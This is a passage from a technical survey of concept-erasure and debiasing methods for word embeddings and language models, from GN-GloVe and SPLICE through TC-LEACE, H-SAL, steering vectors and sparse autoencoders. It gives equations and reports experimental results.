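An early attempt built the separation into training. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, objected that the neutralising method of Bolukbasi and colleagues depends on a classifier to decide which words are neutral, and that it discards gender information that matters in fields such as medicine. Their GN-GloVe vectors reserve the last number for gender. Training minimises

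J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_G is the usual GloVe objective, which fits the word vectors to co-occurrence counts. J_D is low when the last coordinate differs greatly between words that are male by definition and words that are female by definition. J_E penalises neutral words whose other coordinates have a component along the gender direction.

The group tested factual gender with 440 questions. Each offered four word pairs, including one that matches "he" and "she" by definition (such as waiter–waitress) and one that matches only by stereotype (such as doctor–nurse). GN-GloVe ranked the definitional pair first in 97.7 percent of questions, compared with 80.2 percent for ordinary GloVe and 84.1 percent for neutralised GloVe. On the 40 questions whose definitional pair was not used in training, GN-GloVe scored 75 percent, ordinary GloVe 57.5 percent and neutralised GloVe 25 percent. Neutralised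 GloVe's low score suggests that neutralising had damaged the factual gender information in words outside its lists.

GN-GloVe tries to confine gender to the last number of each word's vector, but it does not separate fact from stereotype. That number differs greatly between "waiter" and "waitress", and it also leans in opposite directions for "doctor" and "housekeeper". Dropping it removes both factual and stereotyped gender information. On the WinoBias pronoun test, the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences was 30.2 points with ordinary GloVe, 20.5 with GN-GloVe and 16.1 with GN-GloVe without its last number. Gonen and Goldberg's clusters showed that the remaining numbers still contained gender information.

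Arduini, Noci and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, tried to separate gender from occupation after training. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Albert Einstein, born in, Ulm), and an embedding algorithm gives each person or thing in it a vector. They used about 200,000 triples about Americans from DBpedia, a database built from Wikimedia projects. Even after they deleted the triples that stated people's gender, the embeddings still captured gender from the rest of the graph.

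Their method trains a filter network F against a second network D that tries to predict gender from the filtered vectors. The filter minimises, and D maximises,

λ × average ‖F(h) − h‖² + average log-probability that D gives to the true gender

The first term keeps each filtered vector close to the original vector h. With embeddings from an algorithm called TransH, accuracy at predicting gender fell from 67 percent to between 44 and 54, while accuracy at predicting occupation stayed at 48 to 49 percent. With TransD, another algorithm, gender accuracy fell from 68 percent to about 50, and occupation accuracy fell from 49 percent to between 41 and 44, so staying close to the original vector evidently did not always preserve information about occupation. The original vectors revealed gender only weakly, and the group described the method as work in progress.

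### SPLICE: fixing the covariance that must stay

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, added occupation to the problem that LEACE solves. Let σ be the covariance of the vectors with gender, as before, and τ their covariance with the label for the task, such as surgeon or nurse. SPLICE, which later papers spell SPLINCE, finds the matrix P that will

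minimise the average of ‖Px − x‖², where Pσ = 0 and Pτ = τ

The first condition, which comes from LEACE, prevents any linear probe from predicting gender. The second keeps the representations' covariance with occupation unchanged.

For one binary concept and one binary task, it is easy to see how the solution works. Suppose the vectors have mean zero. Both LEACE and SPLICE compute a score for gender, a · x, and subtract that multiple of σ:

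r(x) = x − σ (a · x), where a · σ = 1

This turns τ into τ − σ (a · τ), so τ stays the same exactly when a · τ = 0, which means that the gender score does not covary with occupation. LEACE uses the best linear predictor of gender. SPLICE uses the best one among those that have no covariance with occupation. To find it, one whitens the vectors with W = Σ^(−1/2), takes the part of Wσ that is at right angles to Wτ, and calls it u. Then

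r(x) = x − σ (u · Wx) / (u · Wσ)

In the two-dimensional example used for LEACE, the components had variances 4 and 1, and σ was (0.6, 0.3). Now suppose half the people are surgeons, labeled 1, half are nurses, labeled −1, and τ is (0.8, 0). After whitening, Wσ is (0.3, 0.3) and Wτ is (0.4, 0), so u is (0, 0.3). SPLICE therefore uses only the second component, x₂, to detect gender, because the first covaries with occupation. It then subtracts x₂/0.3 times σ, which is (2x₂, x₂).

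| Method | Matrix P | Covariance with gender | Covariance with occupation | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | (0.6, 0.3) | (0.8, 0) | 0 |
| LEACE | [[0.5, −1], [−0.25, 0.5]] | (0, 0) | (0.4, −0.2) | 2.5 |
| SPLICE | [[1, −2], [0, 0]] | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 5 |

In this example, the angle φ between Wσ and Wτ is 45 degrees, and SPLICE changes the vectors twice as much as LEACE. In general the ratio is 1/sin²φ, so the two methods are the same at 90 degrees, while at 10 degrees SPLICE's change is 33 times as large. The extra change is therefore largest when gender and occupation are hardest to separate, and if the two directions coincide, no solution exists. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLICE can distort the vectors and sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

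### What a retrained classifier can recover

LEACE turns each vector in the example into (x₁ − 2x₂) times (0.5, −0.25), and SPLICE turns it into (x₁ − 2x₂, 0). Both keep only the number x₁ − 2x₂. A linear classifier can give this number any weight, so it will reach the same predictions whichever set of vectors it is trained on. Holstege and colleagues prove that this holds for any two projections that remove the same directions, provided the classifier has a single best solution and no penalty on large weights.

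An edit can therefore preserve the covariance and still lose information about occupation. In the example, the best linear predictor explains 16 percent of the variance in the occupation label before σ is removed and 8 percent afterward, whichever of the two methods is used. SPLICE keeps the covariance of the first number with occupation at 0.8, but it raises that number's variance from 4 to 8, so there is more noise around the same signal.

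The choice between the methods matters when the classifier cannot adapt fully. One case is regularisation, a penalty on large weights commonly added to avoid overfitting. After LEACE, the squared weights must be 3.2 times as large as after SPLICE to give x₁ − 2x₂ the same influence, so the penalty suppresses the signal more. The other case is a model that is not retrained. A language model's output layer was trained to read information about occupations from its original place, and SPLICE leaves more of it there.

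Holstege and colleagues tested the first case with BERT and the biographies in Bias in Bios. The task was to recognise professors after removing gender from the representations. They built training sets in which being a professor was increasingly correlated with being a man, and a test set with no such correlation. As the correlation in the training data grew stronger, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE and SAL, both overall and on the combination of gender and job that the classifier handled worst. They found the same pattern when the task was to detect toxic comments and the concept removed was the comment's language.

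### Facts and stereotypes in Llama

For the second case, the group edited the last layer of three of Meta's Llama models without retraining them. They gave each model unfinished sentences such as "the plumber wanted that" and recorded how much more likely it considered "he" than "she" as the next word. Every profession had two scores, one for how male it is by stereotype (high for "plumber") and one for how male it is in fact (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). A regression then separated the two influences:

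log [p(he) / p(she)] = β_stereotype × stereotype score + β_fact × factual score + constant

The table gives exp(β), the factor that multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" when a score rises by one unit. A factor of 1 means the score has no influence.

| Model | Influence | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Fact | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
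| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Fact | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fact | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed the stereotype but slightly overshot, so that a stereotypically male job made "he" a little less likely. SPLICE overshot the most. It also kept more factual influence than LEACE in every model, but that influence fell by almost a third in Llama 3 and rose by more than half in both Llama 2 models, so preserving a covariance in the vectors does not guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same. For "waitress", the increase is probably harmless because it only strengthens a correct prediction.

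On WinoBias, SPLICE improved accuracy more than the other two methods in two of the three models, particularly on sentences that go against the stereotype. In an experiment with photographs, SPLICE removed the concept "smiling" from the raw pixels while preserving "glasses", in a sample where the two mostly went together. It kept the information about glasses by exaggerating it, tending to darken the area around the eyes of people who wore glasses and lighten it for people who did not.

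### Dual debiasing and translation

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, edit a model's weights instead of the vectors that pass through it. Their method, 2DAMA, treats about a third of the model's layers as linear maps and multiplies each by a matrix like LEACE's. They find the stereotyped signal using sentences such as "The salesperson laughed because" with 219 professions that have no factual gender, and the factual signal using the same sentences with 13 pairs such as king and queen.

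The group proves that LEACE would preserve the factual signal if that signal and the stereotype met strict independence conditions, but considers this unlikely in a real model. 2DAMA therefore measures how strongly each dimension covaries with the stereotype and with factual gender, and exempts dimensions from erasure where the stereotype's part is below a threshold. In Llama 2 13B, factual gender was concentrated in a few dimensions, while the stereotype was spread thinly over many. With a threshold of 0.05, the method exempted 12 to 22 dimensions per layer and erased 304 to 782. This removed about 99 percent of the covariance with the stereotype, but also 54 to 69 percent of the covariance with factual gender.

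The exemption brings back some of the stereotype along with the facts. The group measured both influences as slopes in a regression on the difference in probability between "he" and "she". In Llama 2 13B, the exemption raised the factual slope from 0.159 to 0.206 and the stereotype slope from 0.098 to 0.119. In Llama 3 8B, the factual slope rose from 0.157 to 0.209, and the stereotype slope rose slightly more, from 0.084 to 0.140. The original slopes in that model were 0.333 for facts and 0.262 for stereotypes, so 2DAMA still reduced both.

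Translation is a harder test because many languages require a gender that English leaves open. In German, for example, "the salesperson" must become "der Verkäufer" or "die Verkäuferin". Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R, a translation model based on Llama 2, and tested it with WinoMT, which adapts WinoBias-style sentences to translation. The stereotype gap is the difference in F1 between sentences that fit the stereotype and those that go against it. The male–female gap is the difference in F1 between masculine and feminine references.

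| Version | German, stereotype gap | German, male–female gap | Czech, stereotype gap | Czech, male–female gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.5 | 3.7 | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| LEACE without exemptions | 20.5 | 10.0 | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| 2DAMA, threshold 0.05 | 22.6 | 3.3 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| 2DAMA, threshold 1.00 | 22.1 | −10.1 | 22.4 | 7.2 |

With no dimensions exempted, the edit reduced the stereotype gap but made the model noticeably worse at feminine forms than at masculine ones. Exempting some dimensions removed this imbalance in German but only reduced it in Czech. The higher threshold reduced it further in Czech but made the model worse at masculine forms than at feminine ones in German. The exact size of the German improvement is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives a stereotype gap of 14.4 for what appears to be the same setting. General quality fell slightly, by 1.6 points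 for German and 1.2 for Czech on a standard measure of translation from English.

Stereotypes also seem to be partly shared between languages. Editing the model with German sentences alone reduced the stereotype gap from 26.3 to 15.1 in Czech and from 10.2 to 4.0 in Russian. But the male–female gap widened from 2.1 to 21.6 in Czech and from 25.7 to 31.3 in Russian, so preserving factual gender apparently requires examples from the language in question.

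### Two kinds of removal that conflict

So far, removal has counted as successful when nobody can predict gender from the representation across the whole population. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (November 2026) argues that this is the wrong target when a system's legitimate task is correlated with gender.

Suppose 70 percent of men and 30 percent of women hold a certain job. Anyone who knows who holds the job can guess gender from it without seeing a single vector. The paper calls this imputation and measures it by the AUROC, another name for the AUC. Pick a man and a woman at random and guess that the one with the job is the man. In 49 percent of cases he has the job and she does not, so the guess is right. In 42 percent both or neither have it, and a coin toss is right half the time. The total is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70, and in general

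AUROC from the task alone = ½ + |β| / 2

where β is the difference between the two shares, here 0.4. No edit to the vectors can prevent this inference if the job label is known. An edit can only affect what the vectors reveal beyond the job, for example whether a particular surgeon is a woman. The paper calls this conditional leakage.

One might want to remove gender across the whole population and also within each job category. The paper proves that no edit can do both if task and gender are associated and the vectors still contain a linear signal for the task. In the example, consider any linear score for the job. If there is no linear leakage within the job categories, men and women who hold the job have the same average score, s₁, and men and women who do not hold it have the same average, s₀. The overall averages are then

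men: 0.7 s₁ + 0.3 s₀  women: 0.3 s₁ + 0.7 s₀

and they differ by 0.4 (s₁ − s₀). Removal across the whole population requires this difference to be zero, so s₁ must equal s₀, and the score says nothing about the job.

A useful score that satisfies LEACE's condition must therefore have different averages for men and women within at least one job category. Suppose people with the job score 1 point higher than people without it, among both men and women. For the overall averages to match, men must score 0.4 points lower than women in the same job category. A man with the job then scores only 0.6 points higher than a woman without it, while a woman with the job scores 1.4 points higher than a man without it. If there are equally many men and women, the first comparison makes up 49 percent of all pairs of one person with the job and one without, and the second only 9 percent, so the edit makes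 the most common comparison harder.

The conflict also applies to SPLICE, which preserves the task signal by design and so must leave some linear gender information within job categories. A perfect nonlinear eraser has the same problem, because vectors that are independent of gender but still informative about the job must contain information about gender among people with the same job.

### Removing gender within each task label

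The paper's own method, TC-LEACE, removes only what the vectors reveal beyond the task. It relies on a standard way of splitting a covariance:

Cov(x, gender) = (1 − q) c₀ + q c₁ + q (1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here q is the share of people with the job, and c₀ and c₁ are the covariances with gender among people without and with the job. Those two groups have shares of men ρ₀ and ρ₁ and average vectors μ₀ and μ₁. The last term comes entirely from the link between gender and the job. LEACE sets the whole sum to zero, while TC-LEACE sets only c₀ and c₁ to zero and keeps the last term, which means removing at most two directions. Fitting TC-LEACE requires labels for both gender and job, but applying it requires neither.

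The main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, which is air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. The attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for pneumothorax, which reveals a patient's medical history. About 88 percent of the images with a tube also showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11 percent of those without one, so predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of 0.886. The table shows results for vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

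| AUROC for | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, all patients together | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, within the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE's vectors would have passed a check across all patients, since 0.804 is below the AUROC from the diagnosis alone. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. TC-LEACE hid the tube about as well as LEACE and recovered three quarters of the accuracy that linear probes had lost. The advantage was small for neural networks because LEACE had barely reduced their accuracy. Neither method stopped a nonlinear attacker, and neither is guaranteed to.

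Some of LEACE's leakage could have come from fitting the edit on one set of patients and testing it on another, so the researchers refitted both methods on the same vectors they tested. A linear attacker given the diagnosis still reached 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE, where 0.5 is chance. Another method, which subtracts the average difference between people with and without the attribute, increased leakage. It raised a neural network's AUROC within diagnoses by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the unedited vectors. The average difference includes the part due to the diagnosis, so among patients with the same diagnosis the method probably subtracts too much and leaves a new trace of the attribute.

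The benefit of TC-LEACE depends on how strongly task and attribute are linked. The researchers tested 85 pairs of attributes on photographs of celebrities, using vectors from four image models. LEACE left 91.5 to 97.3 percent of the leakage within task labels. In the third of pairs with the strongest links, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of LEACE's loss on comparisons between people who differed in the hidden attribute. In the third with the weakest links, TC-LEACE lost slightly more than LEACE. The average improvement over all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The X-ray result is much clearer, but it comes from a single pair of attributes, and only 170 images showed a tube without a pneumothorax.

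### When group information should stay

TC-LEACE is still based on the assumption that gender should be hidden once the task is known. For some tasks, the correct answer depends on a difference between groups. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clothing shop that bans headwear and is interviewing a job applicant. American law lets the shop refuse a baseball cap but generally requires it to accommodate a hijab. A model that treated every group identically would get this wrong. A model may even need to represent a stereotype, because without any association between women and shopping it cannot recognise that stereotype when someone else uses it.

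Wang and colleagues examined 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that 32 reward a model for treating all groups the same. They built eight new ones, each with 1,000 questions where the right answer distinguishes between groups and 1,000 where it does not. Four concern facts, such as law or the make-up of occupations, and four concern values, such as which of two remarks is more harmful. They scored ten models from 2024 with two measures:

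difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where none was due)

Random guessing gives one third on both new measures, difference awareness and contextual awareness. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, the two fairest models on older tests, had nearly perfect scores there but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

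The researchers then added common instructions to reduce bias, such as a request to avoid stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. Instructions to notice differences had the opposite effect, but made the models draw distinctions where none were due. These experiments changed prompts rather than representations, so they are only indirect evidence about concept erasure. Still, they show that asking a model to be fair can make it stop giving a correct answer, and removing the information from its vectors could make that error harder to reverse.

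It is also unclear whether the low scores mean that models can't recognise relevant differences. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) questions this common conclusion. If a model has the knowledge but fails to use it, better instructions or training might help it do so, whereas erasure would remove the knowledge.

Ignoring a group can itself do harm. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) discuss erasure in the social sense, such as when a newspaper calls a bisexual athlete gay or a list of blocked words prevents people from discussing race. They define erasure as a loss of emphasis on some target in a system's output. To show that erasure has occurred, one needs to say what information the output should reflect, what a better output would look like, and which unjust pattern the actual output continues.

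This definition helps to separate harmless from harmful removal. A program might summarise the biography of a hospital's first female surgeon without mentioning that she was the first woman in the role. The biography contained the fact, a better summary would include it, and the omission continues a history of overlooking women's achievements. A classifier that only has to output "surgeon" also omits her gender, but nobody expects that label to include it. An edit to the vectors that is harmless in the classifier could therefore be harmful in the summariser.

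### The case for blindness, and named criteria

The strongest reason to hide gender from a decision system is that the decisions it learns from may be unfair. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied this with 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They took the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, as the truth, then added b points on average to men's scores and subtracted b from women's. Models trained on the altered scores received text embeddings of the applications. To measure bias, the researchers rewrote each application in a male and a female version and compared the predictions. In theory,

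bias = bias with fair scores + 2b × (change in the predicted probability of "male")

where the change is between the female and the male version. With ordinary embeddings this change was 0.91, so the model would inherit almost all of the unfairness. When b was 2.5, women almost vanished from the top fifth of applicants.

Replacing names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender before computing the embeddings worked poorly, because a classifier could still predict gender with an AUC of 81.3 percent, down from 99.6. Making every number in the embeddings uncorrelated with gender moved the proportions of men and women admitted closer to the proportions who applied. If one group is better qualified on average, this penalises some of its members, and the admitted class had lower true scores than with the researchers' own method.

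That method, rubric embeddings, builds the representation from named criteria instead of removing anything. The researchers and admissions staff drew up 396 measures relevant to admission, covering areas such as coursework, work experience and recommendation letters. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored each application on all of them, and the model that ranked applicants received only those scores. Gender was now hard to predict, with an AUC of 61.7 percent, and swapping an applicant's apparent gender had almost no effect. At every level of injected unfairness, this method produced the admitted class with the best gender balance and the highest true scores.

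Part of that success follows from the study's design, because the true scores came from admissions officers and the rubric describes what those officers look for, so the two should agree well. The rubric also did well when judged by earlier grades and standard test results, but it was not always best. It cannot correct unfairness that works through a legitimate criterion. When the researchers simulated scores that favoured economics, business and engineering graduates, who are mostly men, the quality of the admitted class fell because the rubric includes the applicant's subject.

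Rubrics make the choice between awareness and blindness less stark, because the language model that reads the applications keeps all its information about men and women and only the ranking model is blind. Rubrics suit decisions where experts can list what should count, although writing the list takes them a lot of time. They work poorly for other decisions, such as medical predictions where sex affects the risk and admissions policies that deliberately consider group membership.

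## Finding stereotyped concepts without labels

Most erasure methods, including recent ones, need a person to choose the concept and label examples of it. On a set of tweets, the method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* preserved information about sentiment without sentiment labels, but it needed a label for each writer's race. Organisations often lack such labels because people do not disclose their race or gender, or because the law restricts collecting this information. Labels also help only with biases that somebody has already thought of. Several methods try to avoid one or both of these problems.

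### TaCo: splitting representations into concepts

With TaCo, short for "targeted concept erasure", researchers split a model's representations into concepts first and work out afterwards which of them concern gender. Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023), in *TaCo*, tested it on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and three other language models, all of which they had trained to predict occupations from the Bias in Bios biographies. The method has four steps:

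1. Stack the final vectors of all the biographies into a table A, one row for each person, and use a singular value decomposition to approximate it as A ≈ UW. Each of the 20 rows of W is a pattern that recurs across the vectors, which the group calls a concept. Each row of U lists how strongly one biography shows each pattern.
2. Score every concept for its importance to gender and its importance to occupation.
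3. Delete the concepts with the highest ratio of gender importance to occupation importance, and train a new occupation classifier on what is left.
4. Train a new classifier, a small neural network, to predict gender from the remaining vectors.

The scoring step uses one classifier for gender and one for occupation. A program multiplies each biography's amount of every concept by a random number between 0 and 1 and records how the classifier's output changes. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index,

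S_i = average of Var(output | all multipliers except M_i) / Var(output)

where M_i is the multiplier for concept i. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when only concept i changes. An index near zero means that the classifier hardly uses the concept.

In the doctoral thesis *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, Jourdan (2024) gives figures for three of RoBERTa's concepts. To find out what each concept represented, Jourdan hid one word of a biography at a time and measured how much the concept changed.

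| Concept | Importance for gender | Importance for occupation | Ratio | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 5% | 6.4 | Words such as "she" and "his" |
| 8 | 16% | 12% | 1.3 | Occupations with few men or few women |
| 19 | 12% | 33% | 0.4 | Professors |

Deleting concept 1 lowered the accuracy of gender prediction from 96 to 82.3 percent and that of occupation prediction from 86.4 to 86.3 percent. Deleting four concepts lowered gender accuracy to 79.4 percent without further reducing occupation accuracy. This was slightly better than removing names, pronouns and other gendered words from the biographies before training, which gave 79.8 percent for gender and 86 percent for occupation. Occupation accuracy began to drop only after the thirteenth deletion.

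TaCo destroys the concepts it deletes, so no classifier can recover them, as Jourdan and colleagues argue, but a classifier can still recover gender from the concepts that remain. Several columns of U can carry gender at once, even though they are orthogonal. Concept 8 reveals gender through occupations, and deleting concept 1 leaves concept 8 unchanged. Someone who knew only a person's occupation could guess their gender correctly 62 percent of the time, so a classifier that reaches 79.4 percent is still picking up a good deal more than occupation.

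Only the first step of TaCo works without labels. Ranking the concepts requires knowing the gender of everyone in the training data, so the method would not help an organisation that lacks this information. TaCo does let people inspect a concept before deleting it, but whether they can understand the concept depends on the decomposition. In the paper's tests, a version that used principal component analysis hid gender slightly better, but its concepts had no recognisable meaning. No concept is guaranteed to be mainly about gender either, and in an unlucky case all 20 could mix gender and occupation.

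### H-SAL: profiles in place of labels

SAL removes the directions along which vectors vary most strongly together with a label. Its developers have since replaced the label with text that people write about themselves. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, call this version H-SAL, for "hidden SAL". They applied it to a system that predicts whether an answer on a question-and-answer website is helpful. If x is the vector for a question and its answer, and h is the vector for the author's profile, the program computes

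Ω = average of x hᵀ

and uses a singular value decomposition to find the k directions in x that vary most strongly with the profiles. It then removes them:

x ← x − U_k U_kᵀ x

where the columns of U_k are those k directions. One profile in the data mentions a job at a university in Nebraska, and another says that its author is a native speaker of American English. The directions that answers share with such profiles should therefore include traces of the author's country. A single run can remove traces of several traits, and nobody has to name them.

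This works only if the link carries over from answer to profile to trait, which it need not do. Suppose the correlation is a between answer and profile and b between profile and trait, and no correlation among the three is negative. Then the correlation between answer and trait is at least

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a and b are both 0.9, the result is 0.62, so a direction that answers share with profiles must also reveal the trait. If both are 0.7, the result is below zero, and the direction may not reveal the trait. Classifiers predicted gender from the profiles with 62 to 75 percent accuracy. Even 75 percent accuracy corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5 between guess and truth, so the support for H-SAL comes mainly from experiments.

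### Results on Stack Exchange

Shao and colleagues took their data from four Stack Exchange sites: Stack Overflow (about programming), Mathematics, Super User (about computers) and English. An answer counted as helpful if its score from other users reached a threshold, and half of the answers did. They compared groups of authors by display name, gender, country, reputation and engagement with the site. They inferred gender from first names, using British birth records. The group gap is based on differences in true-positive rates, as in the tests on biographies, and covers both helpful and unhelpful answers. As a control, they removed 50 random directions, as many as H-SAL removed.

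The table shows accuracy and group gap on Stack Overflow, in percentage points, averaged over BERT, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

| Trait | No removal | Random directions | SAL, with labels | H-SAL, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display name | 69.2 / 4.9 | 68.8 / 4.2 | 68.4 / 2.0 | 67.5 / 1.3 |
| Gender | 56.7 / 0.3 | 55.9 / 0.8 | 56.1 / 0.8 | 54.3 / 1.5 |
| Country | 67.4 / 11.5 | 67.0 / 10.8 | 66.8 / 3.4 | 65.1 / 2.0 |
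| Reputation | 69.2 / 8.6 | 68.8 / 7.7 | 68.4 / 0.2 | 67.5 / 0.3 |
| Engagement | 68.6 / 7.7 | 68.2 / 6.7 | 67.5 / 0.5 | 66.6 / 0.5 |

For every trait except gender, H-SAL closed most of the gap while random removal barely changed it, so the profiles can be used to find relevant directions. H-SAL also did better than SAL for display names and countries. Part of that advantage may come from removing more directions, since SAL normally removes only a few. When SAL also removed 50 directions, its gap fell to 1.6 for display names but stayed at 3.4 for countries. Results were weaker on the English site, where the gap between countries was 10.1 points at first, 9.4 after H-SAL and 9.2 after random removal.

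H-SAL lowered accuracy by about two points on Stack Overflow and by up to 3.9 points on Mathematics, a large drop for a classifier that starts only about 5 to 19 points above guessing. One likely reason is that a profile and an answer share more than social traits. For example, a topologist's profile and answers will both be about topology, and H-SAL cannot distinguish expertise from nationality.

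The results for gender are inconclusive. On Super User, the gap fell from 11.6 to 10.4 points, but random removal also reduced it to 10.7. The sample size explains these small changes better than a weak gender gap in the original models, which is the explanation Shao and colleagues give. The gender test on Super User had only 376 answers, and the uncertainty interval for the original gap ran from 4.7 to 22.3 points. That gap was also larger than the Super User gap for any other trait.

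Choosing k, the number of directions, also required labels. The researchers used 50 because this reduced the gaps most, which they needed the labels to measure. They suggest that others look for a sudden drop in how strongly successive directions vary with the profiles, or set a limit on lost accuracy. In their example from the Mathematics site, however, the decline was gradual. The choice matters because with 5 directions instead of 50, the reputation gap on Stack Overflow fell only to 2.1.

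### A gender vector from the model's own predictions

A language model can also supply the labels itself. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, gave eight chat models sentences that ChatGPT had written around stereotypically masculine or feminine traits, and asked which gender each sentence described. They took the probability that the model's next word would be "she", "woman" or another word from a female list, and subtracted the probability of a word from a male list:

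s = P(female words) − P(male words)

Prompts with a score above 0.05 count as female, those below −0.05 as male and the rest as neutral. Let h be the model's internal vector at the end of a prompt and h₀ the average of these vectors over the neutral prompts. The vector for "female" is then a weighted average over the female prompts,

v_female = Σ s (h − h₀) / Σ s

and the vector for "male" follows in the same way. After scaling both to length 1, the researchers subtract one from the other to get the gender vector. A prompt with a score of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with a score of 0.1, whereas the usual difference of averages would count them equally. They compute a vector for each layer and keep the one whose projections best separate female from male on new prompts.

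The weighting made the vector better at predicting the models' answers. For Qwen-7B, the correlation between projection and score was 0.88, compared with 0.69 for the difference of averages. Cyberey and colleagues then subtracted each internal vector's component along the gender vector at the chosen layer. They measured bias by the root mean square of s, which averaged 0.57 over the eight models before the edit. This average fell to 0.18 with the weighted vector and 0.28 with the difference of averages. The effect varied widely between models, with bias falling from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral Nemo but only from 0.63 to 0.37 in OLMo 2.

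Probably not all of this reduction is a reduction in bias. Most of the original sentences contained words gendered by definition, and the researchers neutralised them in only half of the data. When a sentence is about "her", a model that predicts "female" is right. An edit that pushes its score to zero makes the model worse at reading, but the measure counts this loss of factual gender as a success.

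Two further tests come closer to stereotypes, and the edit had to be adjusted for both. In one, Qwen-1.8B chose a pronoun for sentences about people such as surgeons. Nearly all the prompts projected onto the female side, including those for which the model preferred "he", so the edit undercorrected the male ones. It worked better after the researchers subtracted the average vector of a third of the test sentences and made the edit 1.5 times as strong. In the other test, the model gave an occupation for a person with a given first name. After a similar correction, the frequency of "nurse", "doctor" and "software engineer" differed less between men's and women's names.

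### Sparse autoencoders

All the methods so far look for gender or for whatever a profile reveals. A sparse autoencoder is more open-ended. It is a small network that splits a model's internal vector into a much longer list of numbers, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. A single number in the original vector can respond to several unrelated concepts, and the hope is that each feature will respond to just one. In one common design, the network computes

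z = the 50 largest entries of (E h + b), with all others set to 0

ĥ = D z + c

and training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖², the error in rebuilding the vector h from its active features. This requires no labels.

In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) tested whether such features reveal the social themes of a text. They trained a small language model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and the Brontë sisters, and then trained an autoencoder on each of the model's eight layers. The autoencoders expanded the model's 896-number vectors to between 2,688 and 4,480 features.

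The features have no names, so the researchers wrote 665 short prompts and labelled them by hand with eleven concepts, such as female, male, marriage, wealth and duty. A feature counted as a detector of a concept if it was active more often when the concept was present. The researchers ranked detectors by average precision, which is 1 if a feature responds more strongly to every prompt with the concept than to any prompt without it.

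The best detector, for "male", scored 0.74, but layer averages were only 0.22 to 0.27. "Female" was the main concept for 121 features and "male" for 74. Many features responded to two concepts, and these pairs linked gender, family and marriage throughout the model. In the last layer, marriage was also strongly tied to wealth and society but only weakly to love. Mahran and Simbeck think this reflects the novels, in which characters often marry for money or security.

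Some of that pattern may come from the prompts. For example, "his wife" has the labels marriage, female and male, so a feature that responds to the word "wife" will tend to link marriage with women regardless of how the novels portray either. Using the same prompts on a model trained on different books would show how much of the pattern comes from the novels.

In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) used existing autoencoders for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with eight or nine billion parameters. They used a set of questions about stereotypes to select features. In one example, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a cab by phone, and the question is who was uncomfortable with the phone. The text doesn't give enough information to tell. They kept the features whose activity differed most between the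 stereotyped answer, here "grandfather", and the alternative, "grandson".

For one set of autoencoders, 139 of the selected features had descriptions in a public catalogue, and 123 of these matched the social category of the questions, such as age. This shows that the features concern the right category, but not that they represent stereotypes. "Grandfather" and "grandson" differ in age by definition, so a feature for old people would also be selected. Switching off individual features sometimes reduced measured bias and sometimes increased it.

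### What a person still decides

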